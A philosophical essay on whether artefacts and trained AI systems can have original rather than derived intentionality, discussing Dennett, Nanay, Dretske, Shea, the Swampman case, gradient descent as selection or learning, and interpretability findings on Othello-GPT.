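Nanay's other objection would apply even if Neander had won that dispute. He thinks that calling a computer's intentionality derived implies that the programmer's design is *sufficient* to explain what the computer is for, not just part of the explanation. The design doesn't have to explain everything the computer does, since the computer also needs electricity. Similarly, a corkscrew's design does not fully explain why it opens a bottle, because somebody has to know how to use it, but the design is enough to explain why opening bottles is its function.

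A craftsman who makes a single corkscrew designs the very object that has the function. The designer of a factory-made corkscrew may never have seen the one in a customer's kitchen, which has its function because it belongs to the type the designer had in mind. Hearts are like factory-made corkscrews in this respect. Past selection acted on the hearts of Jones's ancestors, not on his own, so his heart gets its function from theirs only if it is the same type of thing. Nanay argues that Dennett has no acceptable way to say what makes it the same type.

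The most popular answer to what makes something a heart is that its function is to pump blood. Dennett would be arguing in a circle if he used that function to classify Jones's heart as a heart, because he wants to explain why it has that function.

Dennett cannot define hearts by their shape either, because it varies between species. A fish's heart has one auricle, the chamber that receives blood, while an amphibian's has two. Only crocodiles, birds and mammals have two separate ventricles, the chambers that pump blood out. Even within one species, a badly malformed heart is still a heart. Nor can he define hearts as whatever actually pumps blood, because a malformed heart may fail to do so.

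The remaining proposal is that descent determines a trait's type, so that two traits are of the same type if copies of the same genes produced them. Some biologists object that genes never produce a trait alone, since development also depends on conditions inside and outside the cells. Nanay thinks a defender of the proposal could meet this objection by also requiring a shared pattern of development.

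Nanay's stronger objection is that classifying traits by descent depends on knowing their functions, so the account is still circular. An eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian are related by descent, but one is a wing and the other is a leg. Counting only recent ancestors would separate them, but the eagle's *eyes* seem to be the same type of thing as the amphibian's eyes, although the two animals are just as far apart in time. Nanay thinks the only relevant difference is that selection continued to favour eyes for seeing, while it began to favour forelimbs for something new. To say which ancestors are recent enough, we therefore have to know what selection favoured the trait for, which is its function.

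Dennett can escape this circle, because he does not need a complete system for sorting traits into types. He can say that a trait is for whatever effect recently caused selection to keep the traits from which it was copied. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed an account of this kind in 1994. On this account, the eagle's wing is for flying, because selection kept the forelimbs of its recent ancestors for being good for flying. Selection kept the forelimbs of much earlier ancestors because they were good for walking, but that was too long ago to affect what the wing is for now.

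The same reasoning applies to the eagle's eyes, which selection has kept over the same recent period because they let it see. The amphibian's eyes had the same function because selection was keeping eyes for that reason in its day too. This doesn't require deciding first whether the two animals' eyes are one type of thing. The account also covers the malformed heart, which comes from hearts that pumped. It is not circular, because what earlier hearts and wings did for their owners is a matter of cause and effect, which biologists can investigate without knowing what the present ones are for.

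The same problem arises for artefacts, and the same answer works. A factory might change its corkscrews a little every year until it was selling a tool for pulling up tent pegs. This year's model would be for tent pegs because that is why people have recently been buying it, and we would not need a theory of types to know this. There would be unclear cases in the years between, as there must have been while forelimbs were evolving into wings. Dennett in particular can accept such cases, since he thinks that functions are sometimes indeterminate.

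Nanay has therefore not shown that natural selection cannot settle what hearts or minds are for. But he may be right that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours is not. He grants that selection's lack of an advance plan does not hurt Dennett, provided that selection explains our intentionality in the same way as a programmer's design explains a computer's. This concedes too much, because a programmer who decides that a certain state will stand for a customer's address can already think about addresses. Selection might explain a function just as completely, but it would not be passing on content of its own.

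### History and present ability

All these replies on Dennett's behalf assume that a thing's history determines what it is for. His argument requires this assumption, since human intentionality could hardly be derived from natural selection if past selection made no difference to it. So does his verdict that the relocated coin detector's first response in Panama means nothing, which rests only on the fact that nobody had chosen the machine to detect coins there.

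Near the end of the same chapter, however, Dennett gives nearly the opposite advice. He says that what an object is evidently good at is a more reliable guide to its function than how its design developed. He cites in support a passage by Darwin that Gould had quoted in discussing the panda's thumb. Darwin imagined a man who builds a machine for a special purpose out of old wheels, springs and pulleys. He thought we could say the whole machine was specially contrived for that purpose, whatever its parts had done before. Dennett says the panda's thumb does its job excellently, and that this is how we can be so sure what its job is.

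Dennett seems to be offering more than advice about evidence. Complicated organs that are very good at something usually got that way because selection favoured them for it, so a biologist who knows what an organ does well can make a sound guess about its past. If that were all Dennett meant, history would still settle the function, and present ability would be a clue to the history. But he dismisses the choices that people made about an object in the past as "inert historical facts", which he would not do if he thought those choices settled its function. He also wants claims about function to remain useful in future.

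In ordinary cases it is hard to tell which view a philosopher holds, because the animals that see well are the ones whose ancestors survived by seeing. In 1987 Donald Davidson invented a case that separates the two views. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp beside Davidson. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, greets them in English, goes to his house and appears to write philosophy there.

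Davidson denied that Swampman recognises anybody, since it has never met anybody before. He also denied that it means anything by its words, because it never learned them. Philosophers who base content on selection reach the same conclusion because Swampman has no ancestors, so selection never favoured anything in it for its effects. Millikan accepts that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs, hopes or fears.

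Dennett's two ways of talking about function lead to opposite conclusions about Swampman. Someone who adopts the intentional stance can predict Swampman's behaviour as well as they could have predicted Davidson's. They will expect it to go to Davidson's house because it believes it lives there, and it will. If belief depends on present abilities, Swampman has beliefs from the moment it appears. But if Dennett applies his rule for the stray coin detector, Swampman's first thoughts mean nothing, because nothing and nobody selected it for any purpose.

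In a short reply published in 1996, Dennett refused to take the Swampman case seriously. He asked whether a creature exactly like a shark would be a shark if a cow gave birth to it, and thought a biologist would take the question for a laboured joke. He is right that science doesn't need a verdict on things that will never happen. But the example is meant to show what Dennett's claim depends on, and it can do that however unlikely Swampman is.

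If Swampman has beliefs, they are not derived from natural selection or from anything else. Davidson had the same abilities, so his beliefs would have had the same content whatever had produced his brain. Selection would explain how people like Davidson came to exist, and their intentionality would be derived only in the causal sense. If Swampman has no beliefs, Dennett keeps a strong connection between content and selection, but he must accept that the intentional stance can work perfectly on something that believes nothing. That would be awkward for him, because he had used the stance's success as a reason to take the robot's intentionality seriously. Bennett's predictable animal with no evolutionary past had raised a similar difficulty.

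Those who think that content depends on history can make Swampman less puzzling by pointing out that it would soon have a history. Within a few weeks it would have met Davidson's friends, mistaken one for another, and learned to tell them apart, although this history would not involve natural selection.

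## Whether learning can give a system meanings of its own

Dretske held that states acquire contents of their own through learning, so on his theory Swampman's first weeks would matter more than its lack of ancestors. Of the sleeper's robot, he told Dennett that people could in principle build an artefact that came to have original intentionality, but not one that had it as soon as they switched it on. At first the robot's detectors would have only the jobs its engineers had assigned them, however well the engineers had foreseen its surroundings. If the robot went on to learn, some of its states could acquire jobs that nobody had assigned.

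This answer contradicts the first premise of Dennett's argument, that no artefact has more than derived intentionality. It also means that the rebellious robot, unlike the spy with his first employer's codebook, has a way to give its states new contents through its own activity.

### How an inner state acquires a job

Dretske explained the process in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He started from indication, the relation between a ringing doorbell and a pressed button. In his strict sense, one thing indicates another only if, given certain background conditions, it never occurs without the other. This leaves no room for mistakes, and Dretske thought that learning makes them possible in four steps:

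1. An animal has an inner state that indicates some condition in its surroundings.
2. A certain movement benefits the animal when that condition holds.
3. These benefits lead the animal's brain to connect the state to the movement, and this happens because the state indicates the condition.
4. The state now has the function of indicating the condition, so it misrepresents when it occurs without it.

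Suppose a rat can get food by pressing a bar, but only while a light is on. The rat already has a perceptual state that indicates when the light is on, but at first this state has no effect on whether the rat presses the bar. After training, the state makes the rat press the bar and has the function of indicating that the light is on.

Dretske illustrates misrepresentation with a bird that eats a monarch butterfly. Monarchs that have fed on poisonous milkweed make birds vomit, and after one such meal the bird avoids anything that looks similar. When it later sees a viceroy, a butterfly with very similar markings that Dretske takes to be good to eat, it flies away. On his theory, the inner state that made the bird flee had acquired the function of indicating the nasty kind of butterfly, so it misrepresented the viceroy.

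Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause comes just before its effect, as when someone moves a mouse and the cursor moves. A structuring cause is whatever made the trigger have that effect, such as the computer's hardware and programming. The sight of the viceroy triggers the bird's flight, and the earlier meal is the structuring cause, because it explains why the bird now flees from a sight that would once have made it attack.

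A thermostat shows why Dretske thought it matters who does the connecting. It contains a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes, and an engineer connected the strip to the furnace because its shape indicates the temperature. The strip has a job for much the same reason as the bird's inner state does, but the engineer put the strip to use, whereas the bird's own brain put the inner state to use, with no other mind involved.

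Dretske's strict notion of indication is a problem for this account. If one monarch in five had fed on a harmless plant, the sight of a monarch would no longer indicate poison in Dretske's sense, but a bird could still learn to avoid monarchs and would be better off for it. Godfrey-Smith (1992) concluded in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to get representation by combining correlation with function fails, although he thought that aspects of the failure pointed towards a better theory. One repair is to let learning recruit states that are reliable enough to be useful.

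### When practice ends and error begins

Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period in which a state acquires its meaning and the later period in which that meaning is fixed. If the bird meets a viceroy while it is still learning, the encounter helps shape the state's function, but if it meets the same viceroy a week later, its reaction is a mistake. Fodor questioned whether learning has such a definite end.

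There is no exact moment at which a child has learned to ride a bicycle, so a vague end to learning does not by itself refute Dretske's account. But it is awkward for him, because he wanted learning to give each state one definite function. Without a definite end to learning, some reactions will be neither correct nor mistaken, as Dennett would expect.

Fodor also had a version of the objection that doesn't depend on timing. Even if the bird meets no viceroys while it is learning, a viceroy *would* have produced the same inner state if one had flown past. This suggests that the state was a sign of "monarch or viceroy" all along, in which case the bird makes no mistake when it flees from a viceroy. Dretske can answer that learning depends on what actually happened, and that a monarch made the bird sick. But that monarch was also an orange and black insect, so the bird's history alone does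 not determine which description gives the state's content. Dretske therefore faces the same disjunction problem with learning that Millikan and Neander face with selection.

Innate states are a further difficulty, because an animal that has never learned anything has no states with learned functions. Dretske accepted this consequence and told Dennett that he did not think there could be innate concepts or beliefs, because people appeal to beliefs and desires to explain behaviour an animal has acquired during its life. On this view, a newly hatched cuckoo has no beliefs about the eggs it pushes out of the nest. That is plausible for the cuckoo, but innate and learned abilities are not always easy to separate.

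In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) describes a case in which learning and natural selection work together. Human infants prefer to look at faces, and this lets them learn the patterns that distinguish one person from another. Suppose an infant learns to recognise a new person without getting any reward for it. The effects of recognising her then don't explain why the infant has this ability. Shea says that the ability still has the function of tracking her, because natural selection favoured a mechanism for learning to tell people apart.

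### Selection as learning by a species

Dennett's main reply was that if learning can give a state a definite function within one lifetime, natural selection can do the same over many generations, because innate mechanisms also arise by trial and error. If the bird's one bad meal can give a state the function of indicating monarchs, thousands of bad meals among its ancestors could give an innate state the same function.

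Dretske's answer in *Explaining Behavior* relied on Sober's claim that selection does not explain why an individual has its traits. Some moths take evasive action when they hear a hunting bat, and so many moths now do this because it helped earlier moths. But according to Dretske, a particular moth responds this way because of the genes it inherited, and it would do so even if the sound no longer had anything to do with bats. The bird, by contrast, is wired as it is because of what its own inner state indicated on the day it got sick.

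This difference matters for explaining an individual's behaviour by what its states mean, but it matters less for explaining what gives a state its function. Selection can determine what a moth's ears are for without explaining how a particular moth came to have them. So Dennett seems right that learning is as much a source of function as selection is.

However, the parity between learned and innate contents also creates a problem for Dennett. If learned contents are original, as Dretske thinks, then by Dennett's own reasoning innate contents are original too, and natural selection no longer makes our intentionality derived. Dennett concluded instead that the meaning Dretske wanted is as derived as the coin detector's, because it is independent of *our* purposes but not of Mother Nature's.

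His best support for this is that learning requires a standard of success, which animals usually get from evolution. The bird learns from its meal because it finds vomiting unpleasant, and it finds vomiting unpleasant because selection favoured birds that disliked it. One could say that selection gave the bird a general instruction to avoid things that make it sick, and that the bird only has to learn which things do.

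But learning can establish purposes that selection never favoured. Shea mentions rats that learn to press a lever which sends a current to the reward centres of their brains. Pressing the lever thereby acquires a function for the rat, although it is bad for the rat's survival and for its genes. In an experiment he describes, people gained 100 points for touching one circle on a screen and lost 100 for touching another that partly overlapped it. They learned to aim for the part of the first circle outside the second. The points explain why they aimed there, and Shea treats why people care about points as a further question. He can therefore say what somebody has learned to do without tracing every reward back to evolution.

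### Functions without evolution

Shea extends Dretske's idea to any system that learns from feedback, including a machine. He starts from Larry Wright's definition, under which a thing has a function if it is there because of something it does. This definition is too broad, because it also applies to a small rock that stays in place on a river bed by holding up a larger rock, and to a leaking gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes near enough to mend it.

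Shea adds two requirements to exclude such cases. The system must be able to produce the outcome from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. There must also be a suitable explanation of why it does so. The explanation can be that natural selection favoured the outcome, that the system learned to produce it from feedback, or, if the system is an organism, that the outcome has helped keep it alive.

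Intentional design can also give a system functions, but Shea sets it aside when he asks where underived content comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content.

He illustrates the theory with a simple machine that moves along a line. One of its inner states tracks its distance from the start, and another holds a target value. The difference between the two drives the wheels, so the machine stops when they match. Suppose the machine needs to recharge its batteries, and its target value changes at random from time to time, sending it to different places. If it happens to reach a power source and recharge, the target value becomes fixed, and the machine then returns to that place from wherever it starts.

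The machine has now learned to reach the power source. If a sensor fault makes it stop somewhere else, Shea would say that the state tracking its position has misrepresented where it is. An engineer built the machine but never chose its destination, so it is a very simple version of the artefact that Dretske thought possible.

The philosopher Justin Garson broadened the selected-effects view in a different way. On his generalized selected effects theory, a trait can get a function without being copied, as long as it has lasted longer than its rivals because of what it did. For example, a developing brain makes more connections between nerve cells than it will keep, and the connections that contribute least tend to disappear. The connections that remain can have functions even though they do not reproduce. But Garson does require differential retention, where some members of a population persist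 while others do not, and this condition is harder for a trained machine to meet.

### What happens in one step of training

Most current AI systems are neural networks, in which simple units pass numbers to one another through connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights usually start at random, and a program adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the network's errors, so engineers don't set them by hand. The standard method, gradient descent, uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes.

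The smallest possible network has a single weight, and its output is that weight multiplied by its input. Suppose the weight is 0.2, the input is 1 and the correct output is also 1. The network's output is 0.2, so the squared error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The gradient is 2 × (0.2 − 1) × 1 = −1.6, and the minus sign means that a higher weight would give a smaller error. The program multiplies the gradient by a step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight:

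0.2 − 0.1 × (−1.6) = 0.36

The squared error is now about 0.41. Another step would raise the weight to 0.488, and further steps would bring it closer and closer to 1.

There was only one network and the program made no copies of it, so there was no population. An evolutionary method might make a hundred copies with slightly different weights, test them all, discard the worst and copy the rest. A system that learned by reward would have to try an output, receive a score, and become more or less likely to repeat it. Gradient descent calculates which direction of change would improve a weight, so it does not have to try 0.3 to find that it would be better than 0.2.

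| | Natural selection | Learning by reward | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Organisms in a population | The actions that one animal tries | Nothing has to vary, since the program calculates the change |
| How improvement lasts | Organisms with the useful trait leave more copies of it | The animal becomes more likely to repeat the action | The weights keep their new values |
| What counts as success | Survival and reproduction | Whatever the animal finds rewarding | A low score on a measure of error that engineers chose |

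Engineers often combine the last two methods. When they train a language model by reward, the model produces several answers, people or another program score them, and gradient descent changes the weights so that answers like the highest-scoring ones become more likely.

### Whether training is a kind of selection

Garson's theory gives the single weight no function because the weight had no rivals, but the patterns in a large network might seem to have some. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) describes the random weights at the start of training as a pool of variation, in which gradient descent strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens the rest. On this account, selection happens only once, because nothing generates new variation that builds on the structure training has produced.

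A network's connections do something like compete. If the tiny network had a second connection with the same input and a weight of 0.8, the two would together give an output of 1, so the error would be zero and the first weight would stay at 0.2. One connection can therefore make it unnecessary for another to grow. But ordinary training fits Garson's condition only loosely, because his theory is about things that persist. Neither connection has outlasted the other, and a weight that goes from 0.2 to 0.9 has changed.

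*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) considers whether gradient descent could be selection that builds up over many rounds. The obvious objection is that its changes are not random, since the gradient biases them towards improvement. The paper compares this with selective breeding, in which people control the variation among offspring. The comparison only partly works, because a breeder chooses the parents but has to wait to see what the offspring are like, whereas gradient descent calculates which change will help before making it. Gradient descent is cumulative in one respect, since each step starts from the weights that the last step produced.

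Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the difference between random mutation and directed change does not matter to theories that base content on function. They argue that both processes optimise something, which makes it clear what the goal is and what it would mean to pursue it abnormally.

Their conclusion is plausible, but a better reason for it is that training makes a network's structure depend on that structure's effects. The gradient measures how a weight affects the error. If the input had been 0, the weight would have had no effect on the output, its gradient would have been 0, and it would have stayed at 0.2. The weight rose to 0.36 because of what it contributes to the output, much as hearts spread because they pump blood. Natural selection achieves this through copying and competition, but it is not obvious that having a function requires them.

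In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière thought it unclear whether language models undergo the relevant kind of selection. They suggested that this might not matter, because on some prominent theories, including Shea's, learning is enough. They had become more confident by 2025, when *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reported them as holding that training is itself a form of selection through learning, and that it stabilises the functions of a model's internal states.

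### Whether training is learning from feedback

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also uses Shea's theory because language models did not evolve. On its reading, a system's states can acquire content once the system interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Training by reward meets the feedback condition fairly directly, because the scores a model's answers receive affect what it does later.

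It is less clear that learning from given answers can give a system meanings of its own. The tiny network had never produced the correct output of 1, so past success cannot explain why it came to produce it. Shea allows for this to some extent, because he accepts that a system can also learn to achieve a result by getting close to it or by suffering when it fails. But he says that someone who picks up a habit just by watching others has not learned it from feedback.

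Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word, or part of a word, in texts that people wrote. This resembles imitation, since the texts are examples of what the model should produce. It also resembles feedback, since the training program measures how far each prediction was from the actual text and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. Feedback seems the closer comparison, because the correction depends on what the model predicted. Someone who thinks feedback must come from the consequences of an action could reasonably disagree.

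Even if all training gives a model functions, different stages may give it different ones. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses Shea's theory to look for a model's standards of success in its training history, which may include learning from people's preferences as well as predicting text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) denies that predicting text gives a model any function that concerns the world beyond language. It adds that it would be odd if the later training determined whether a model has intentionality, since that training is relatively marginal and does not explain why the models are so impressive.

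This second argument is weak if Dretske is right about the bird. One bad meal can give a visual state a new function by connecting it to a new response, even though the meal is a tiny part of the bird's history and does not explain why birds can see so well. A short period of training could do the same for states a model already has.

### Functions from users

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects all attempts to base the content of an AI system's states on its training. It proposes "deployment functions", which depend on what people design, deploy or use a system to do. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded it only for predicting text. The function of a part of the network is whatever that part does to help the system answer questions.

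One difficulty for the proposal is that engineers usually don't know what the parts of a network do. Hurshman argued in 2024 that such parts therefore cannot get functions from anybody's intentions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function, because it helped give the Romans the durable concrete they wanted.

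The main argument for deployment functions is that researchers who study the insides of networks usually want to know why a system succeeds or fails at its present task, and its history may be a poor guide to that. This is a good reason to pay attention to present use, but it does not show that training confers no functions. A guide dog's nose has functions that come from evolution, from the dog's learning and from its owner's needs, and a person can ask about any of them.

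If the functions that fix content come only from deployment, the states of AI systems have derived content in the sense Fodor had in mind when he dismissed the vending machine. Moving a chatbot to a new job could change what its states mean without changing anything inside it, as moving the coin detector to Panama did. If training fixes content, a network's states would keep their content in a new job until further training changed it. Engineers commonly stop changing the weights before they release a system, so in these cases training has a definite end, something like the one marked by Fodor's whistle.

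A defender of original intentionality can object that engineers choose how a network's error is measured, so any functions it gains from training derive from the engineers' purposes. But a psychologist who trains a rat also decides that the light will go with food, and Dretske does not conclude that the rat's states mean what the psychologist intended. The rat would need food even without the psychologist, whereas the network apparently has no such independent need. Dretske's theory relies on benefits to the animal, but Shea's does not require a learner to have needs of its own. The sleeper's robot is closer to the rat in this respect, since it would have to keep finding energy for four centuries after the last engineer had died.

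## Whether the argument puts humans and trained AI on a level

Dennett compared people with an imaginary robot that finds its own energy and protects a person sleeping in a capsule for four centuries. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no body and no such task. But language models are real, unlike the robot, so philosophers can check some of their claims about these models.

### Three verdicts on one answer

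Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of France and it answers "Paris". People who call the meaning of this answer borrowed usually think that the word is about a city only because people use it that way. The comparison between humans and the robot allowed three conclusions, which have different implications for this charge:

| View of people and machines | What it implies about the answer | Is the answer's meaning borrowed? |
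|---|---|---|
| Both have derived intentionality | It is about Paris because of something outside the model | Yes, but so is the meaning of a person's answer |
| Both have original intentionality | It is about Paris in the model's own right | No |
| The distinction is not worth keeping | It is about Paris if reading it that way explains what the model does | The question has no clear sense |

Dennett's argument does not automatically give a language model original intentionality, or even the "real" kind that he granted to sophisticated artefacts in 1995. He required such an artefact to be richly connected with its surroundings and skilled at protecting and controlling itself. His robot met all of these requirements, but a chatbot does little or nothing to protect itself. Derived intentionality is much easier to have, since Dennett attributed it to maps and books as well as to people and robots.

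If Dennett is right, an atlas and its reader both have derived intentionality, but nobody infers that the atlas thinks. Two things can get their meanings from the same kind of source without having equal minds. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about the brain. Some nerve cells in the visual cortex represent edges in the scene without understanding or knowing anything about edges. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that a language model's internal states can have content, but not that the model has a mind.

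Cappelen and Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans and able to know, want and wonder about things. It says they argue that observers make sense of chatbots by attributing a whole set of attitudes and abilities to them at once. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but it does not follow from his comparison with the robot.

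The same paper discusses a doctor who accidentally says something they do not mean. A sentence can evidently have a meaning that its speaker never intended, so the word "Paris" in a chatbot's answer could name the city even if the chatbot means nothing by it. Deciding whether the chatbot means anything requires evidence about how it works. Nanay noted in 2006 that Dennett's strategy had the advantage of not requiring knowledge of what actual computers can do. For the same reason, the strategy cannot show that any particular computer thinks.

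### Developers who plan ahead

Natural selection has no foresight, but the companies that develop language models do. They choose the measure of error, collect the text and decide when training is finished. Dennett can accept this difference, because the sleeper's engineers planned ahead too. He claimed only that selection and engineers can both give a thing's states their functions, not that they work alike in every respect.

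A trained model may even have a better claim to meanings of its own than an ordinary program has, because nobody decides in advance what most of the states inside a large network will stand for. Training shapes these states, and researchers try to work out afterwards what they track. By Haugeland's definition, the states do not derive their content from the developers, who usually had no content in mind for any particular state.

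This also weakens Nanay's objection to comparing people with computers. His claim that a programmer's design is enough to explain what a computer is for fits a payroll program better than a trained network. Nanay himself wrote that the view that computers' intentionality is not merely derived seemed "more and more promising", because some recent systems had acquired impressive abilities without relying on built-in routines.

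### Text that already has meaning

The text used to train a language model already has content, whereas natural selection had none to pass on to the first minds. A model learns the word "Paris" from sentences that people wrote about Paris. The text can therefore meet Haugeland's condition for a source of derived content, even if the developers cannot. This is the best reason to think that a model's meanings are derived in a sense that the first evolved minds' meanings were not.

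In 1990 Harnad illustrated the difficulty of learning meanings from words alone by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, never to the things they stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding difficulty for neural networks the vector grounding problem, because these networks convert words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. In a paper that first circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026, they argue that language models can overcome it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that the problem concerns the link between representations and things in the world, but considers it still unsolved.

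Coelho Mollo and Millière also discuss a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus taps the underwater cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, although it knows no English. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Even if its replies always look sensible, it seems to mean nothing by "coconut", because it has never connected the signal with coconuts.

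Dennett can reply that a long chain of derivation doesn't make content any less real. If one shopper copies another's list, "milk" on the copy still means milk. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium. Most people can talk about it only because others have dealt with it and passed on what they know, but that talk is still about uranium.

The two philosophers acknowledge that people rely on others for some of their links with the world, while a language model trained only on text relies on others for all of them. This difference matters to the dictionary argument because a reader who has learned some Chinese words by encountering the things they name can learn the rest from a Chinese dictionary, but this does not show that someone could learn every word from it. A critic can therefore accept that people refer to uranium by relying on others, but deny that a system could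 refer to everything that way.

Dennett's view of meaning does not require direct contact, since he thought that a shopping list means what it does because of its part in larger purposes. This leaves open whether the relevant purposes for a language model are those of the people who wrote its training text, those of the model's users, or those the model acquired in training.

### Nothing at stake

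A language model does not appear to have the kind of purposes that living things have. An animal that misjudges where food is may starve, but a model that gives a wrong answer suffers no harm. Someone who thinks meaning depends on being alive could therefore deny that the model's states are about anything, however useful its answers are.

Dennett sometimes came close to this view. In a passage from 1990 that Nanay quotes, he considers the inner-ear signals that indicate which way up a person is. He says these signals are about something only because they play an informative role in the "artifact" (the human being) and contribute to its self-preservation. By this standard, the states of a language model that does nothing to preserve itself would not be about anything.

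But the coin detector does nothing to preserve itself either, and Dennett said that its state means "quarter" because its owners want it to detect quarters. On his premises, then, a thing can have content without having anything at stake, as long as somebody else has a use for it. A language model without needs is more like the coin detector than like the sleeper's robot. Its meanings can be real, but they depend on the purposes of the people around it in a way that the robot's might not.

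Philosophers who connect meaning with life also have to say what matters about being alive. If what matters is having to keep oneself going, an artefact could qualify, since the sleeper's robot would stop if it ran out of energy. If it is something only organisms have, these philosophers need to explain how it helps make a state about one thing rather than another. An animal's need for food explains why its mistakes matter to it, but a frog's need for food doesn't determine whether its signal is about flies, food or small dark things.

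A chatbot's good answers cannot settle the dispute, because the octopus's messages might never expose it. Better evidence would have to come from the chatbot's internal states and how it acquired them.

### Predicting text or tracking the world

On theories that base content on selection or learning, a model's states can be about the world only if training favoured them for tracking it. An obvious objection to crediting models with such states is that their basic training rewards only predicting text, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call a model's proximate function. They argue that a model can also have ultimate functions, broader goals that it achieves by predicting text, such as describing things correctly.

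Evolution provides a reason to take this distinction seriously. Everything that natural selection favours contributes to reproduction, but the frog's signal is not about reproduction. Likewise, every state that training strengthens helps the model predict text, but that does not mean every state is about text. One state may help by tracking whether a noun is plural, and another by tracking which character in a story has the key.

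Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that efficient prediction favours states that correspond to situations in the world. Suppose there are 1,000 situations and 1,000 ways of describing each. A system that memorised every description would have to store a million. If the same ways of describing applied to every situation, a system could represent them separately from the situations and need only about 2,000 items. Real language is much less regular, but it still has far more descriptions than situations. A network that identifies the underlying situation can use what it has learned from one description to predict another.

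There is evidence that text contains a great deal of information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite 2021 research in which Liétard and colleagues tried to predict the coordinates of cities and countries from language models' internal representations. The predictions were better than chance for every model, and better for larger models. But something can carry information without representing anything. Smoke carries information about fire, for example, but nobody thinks it represents fire or can be mistaken about it.

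Also, text is a guide to the world only when its writers are right. If most writers repeat a popular falsehood, training will reward a model for repeating it too, because doing so predicts their sentences well. The efficiency argument therefore shows that prediction can produce states that correspond to the situations people describe, which need not be real.

### The network that learned Othello

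The board game Othello offers a simpler case for finding such states. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then become the player's.

In a paper that first appeared in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. They gave it transcripts of games but no information about the rules or the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière recount that the network still developed internal states from which researchers could work out the position on the board.

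In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found a simple form of this code. Particular directions in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, indicate whether each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the player about to move. The researchers then altered the activations so that a disc changed from "yours" to "mine". The network's predictions changed to match, so it was using these states and did not merely contain information that an observer could extract.

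Such a change can make a legal move illegal. Suppose four neighbouring squares in a row are "mine", "yours", "yours" and "empty". The player about to move can place a disc on the empty square, because this traps the two discs in the middle. If the first disc becomes "yours", the move no longer traps those two discs, and it is illegal unless it traps discs in another direction.

This makes "this move is likely" a poor reading of the state for a single square. Who owns a disc can affect whether several moves are legal, and its effect on each move depends on which other discs are nearby. If the network represented the wrong owner for a disc, that one error might explain several wrong predictions. The states for the squares are better understood as information the network uses to compute which moves are likely.

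The reading that the state is about the transcript is harder to rule out. The moves so far determine the whole position, so every state that tracks a disc also tracks whether the transcript is one that puts a disc there. The transcript and the board could differ if someone at a real match wrote down the wrong move. The network's state would then fit the transcript but not the board, so it would be true if it is about the transcript and false if it is about the board, like the belief of someone who has read a misprint.

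Theories of content can support the board reading. For Millikan, the state's content would depend on what had to be the case for the parts of the network that use the state to succeed in training. They succeeded because they predicted a legal move, and the position explains why that move was legal. For Neander, the content would depend on what the network responds to when it produces the state. It responds directly to written moves, but she could say that it responds to the position by responding to them, just as a frog's eye responds to an object by responding to light.

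However, the position might not be on any physical board. A computer can generate legal transcripts without anyone playing a game, and then the position exists only as something the rules define. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that games have "worlds" of their own, with pieces and positions that are not parts of language. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a network trained to predict symbols can represent only symbols, but it does not show that training on ordinary text produces states about physical things. They note that a game's rules are explicit and its standards of success are clear, whereas ordinary text is much messier. They expect prediction alone to produce content about the world only in limited domains.

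Dennett could say that there is no fact about whether the state concerns the transcript or the position. Like the tribe with its word "glug", the network has never had to distinguish the two. But this indeterminacy would be limited, because nobody could interpret the states for the 64 squares equally well as a weather report. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's content may also be partly "alien", because the features that help it predict text need not match human concepts. Both readings might then be only rough translations.

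### Whether fine-tuning can supply a standard of truth

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable chatbot. Part of fine-tuning is training by reward, in which people rank the model's answers, typically under instructions from developers to favour those that are helpful, harmless and honest.

If training tends to favor accurate answers, then the internal states that help produce them persist because they carry information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of carrying that information. A false answer is then a failure because it doesn't match the facts, whether or not it matches what people usually write. The states can have this function even if the model is unreliable, just as a fish's predator detector can have the function of detecting predators even if it is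 often wrong.

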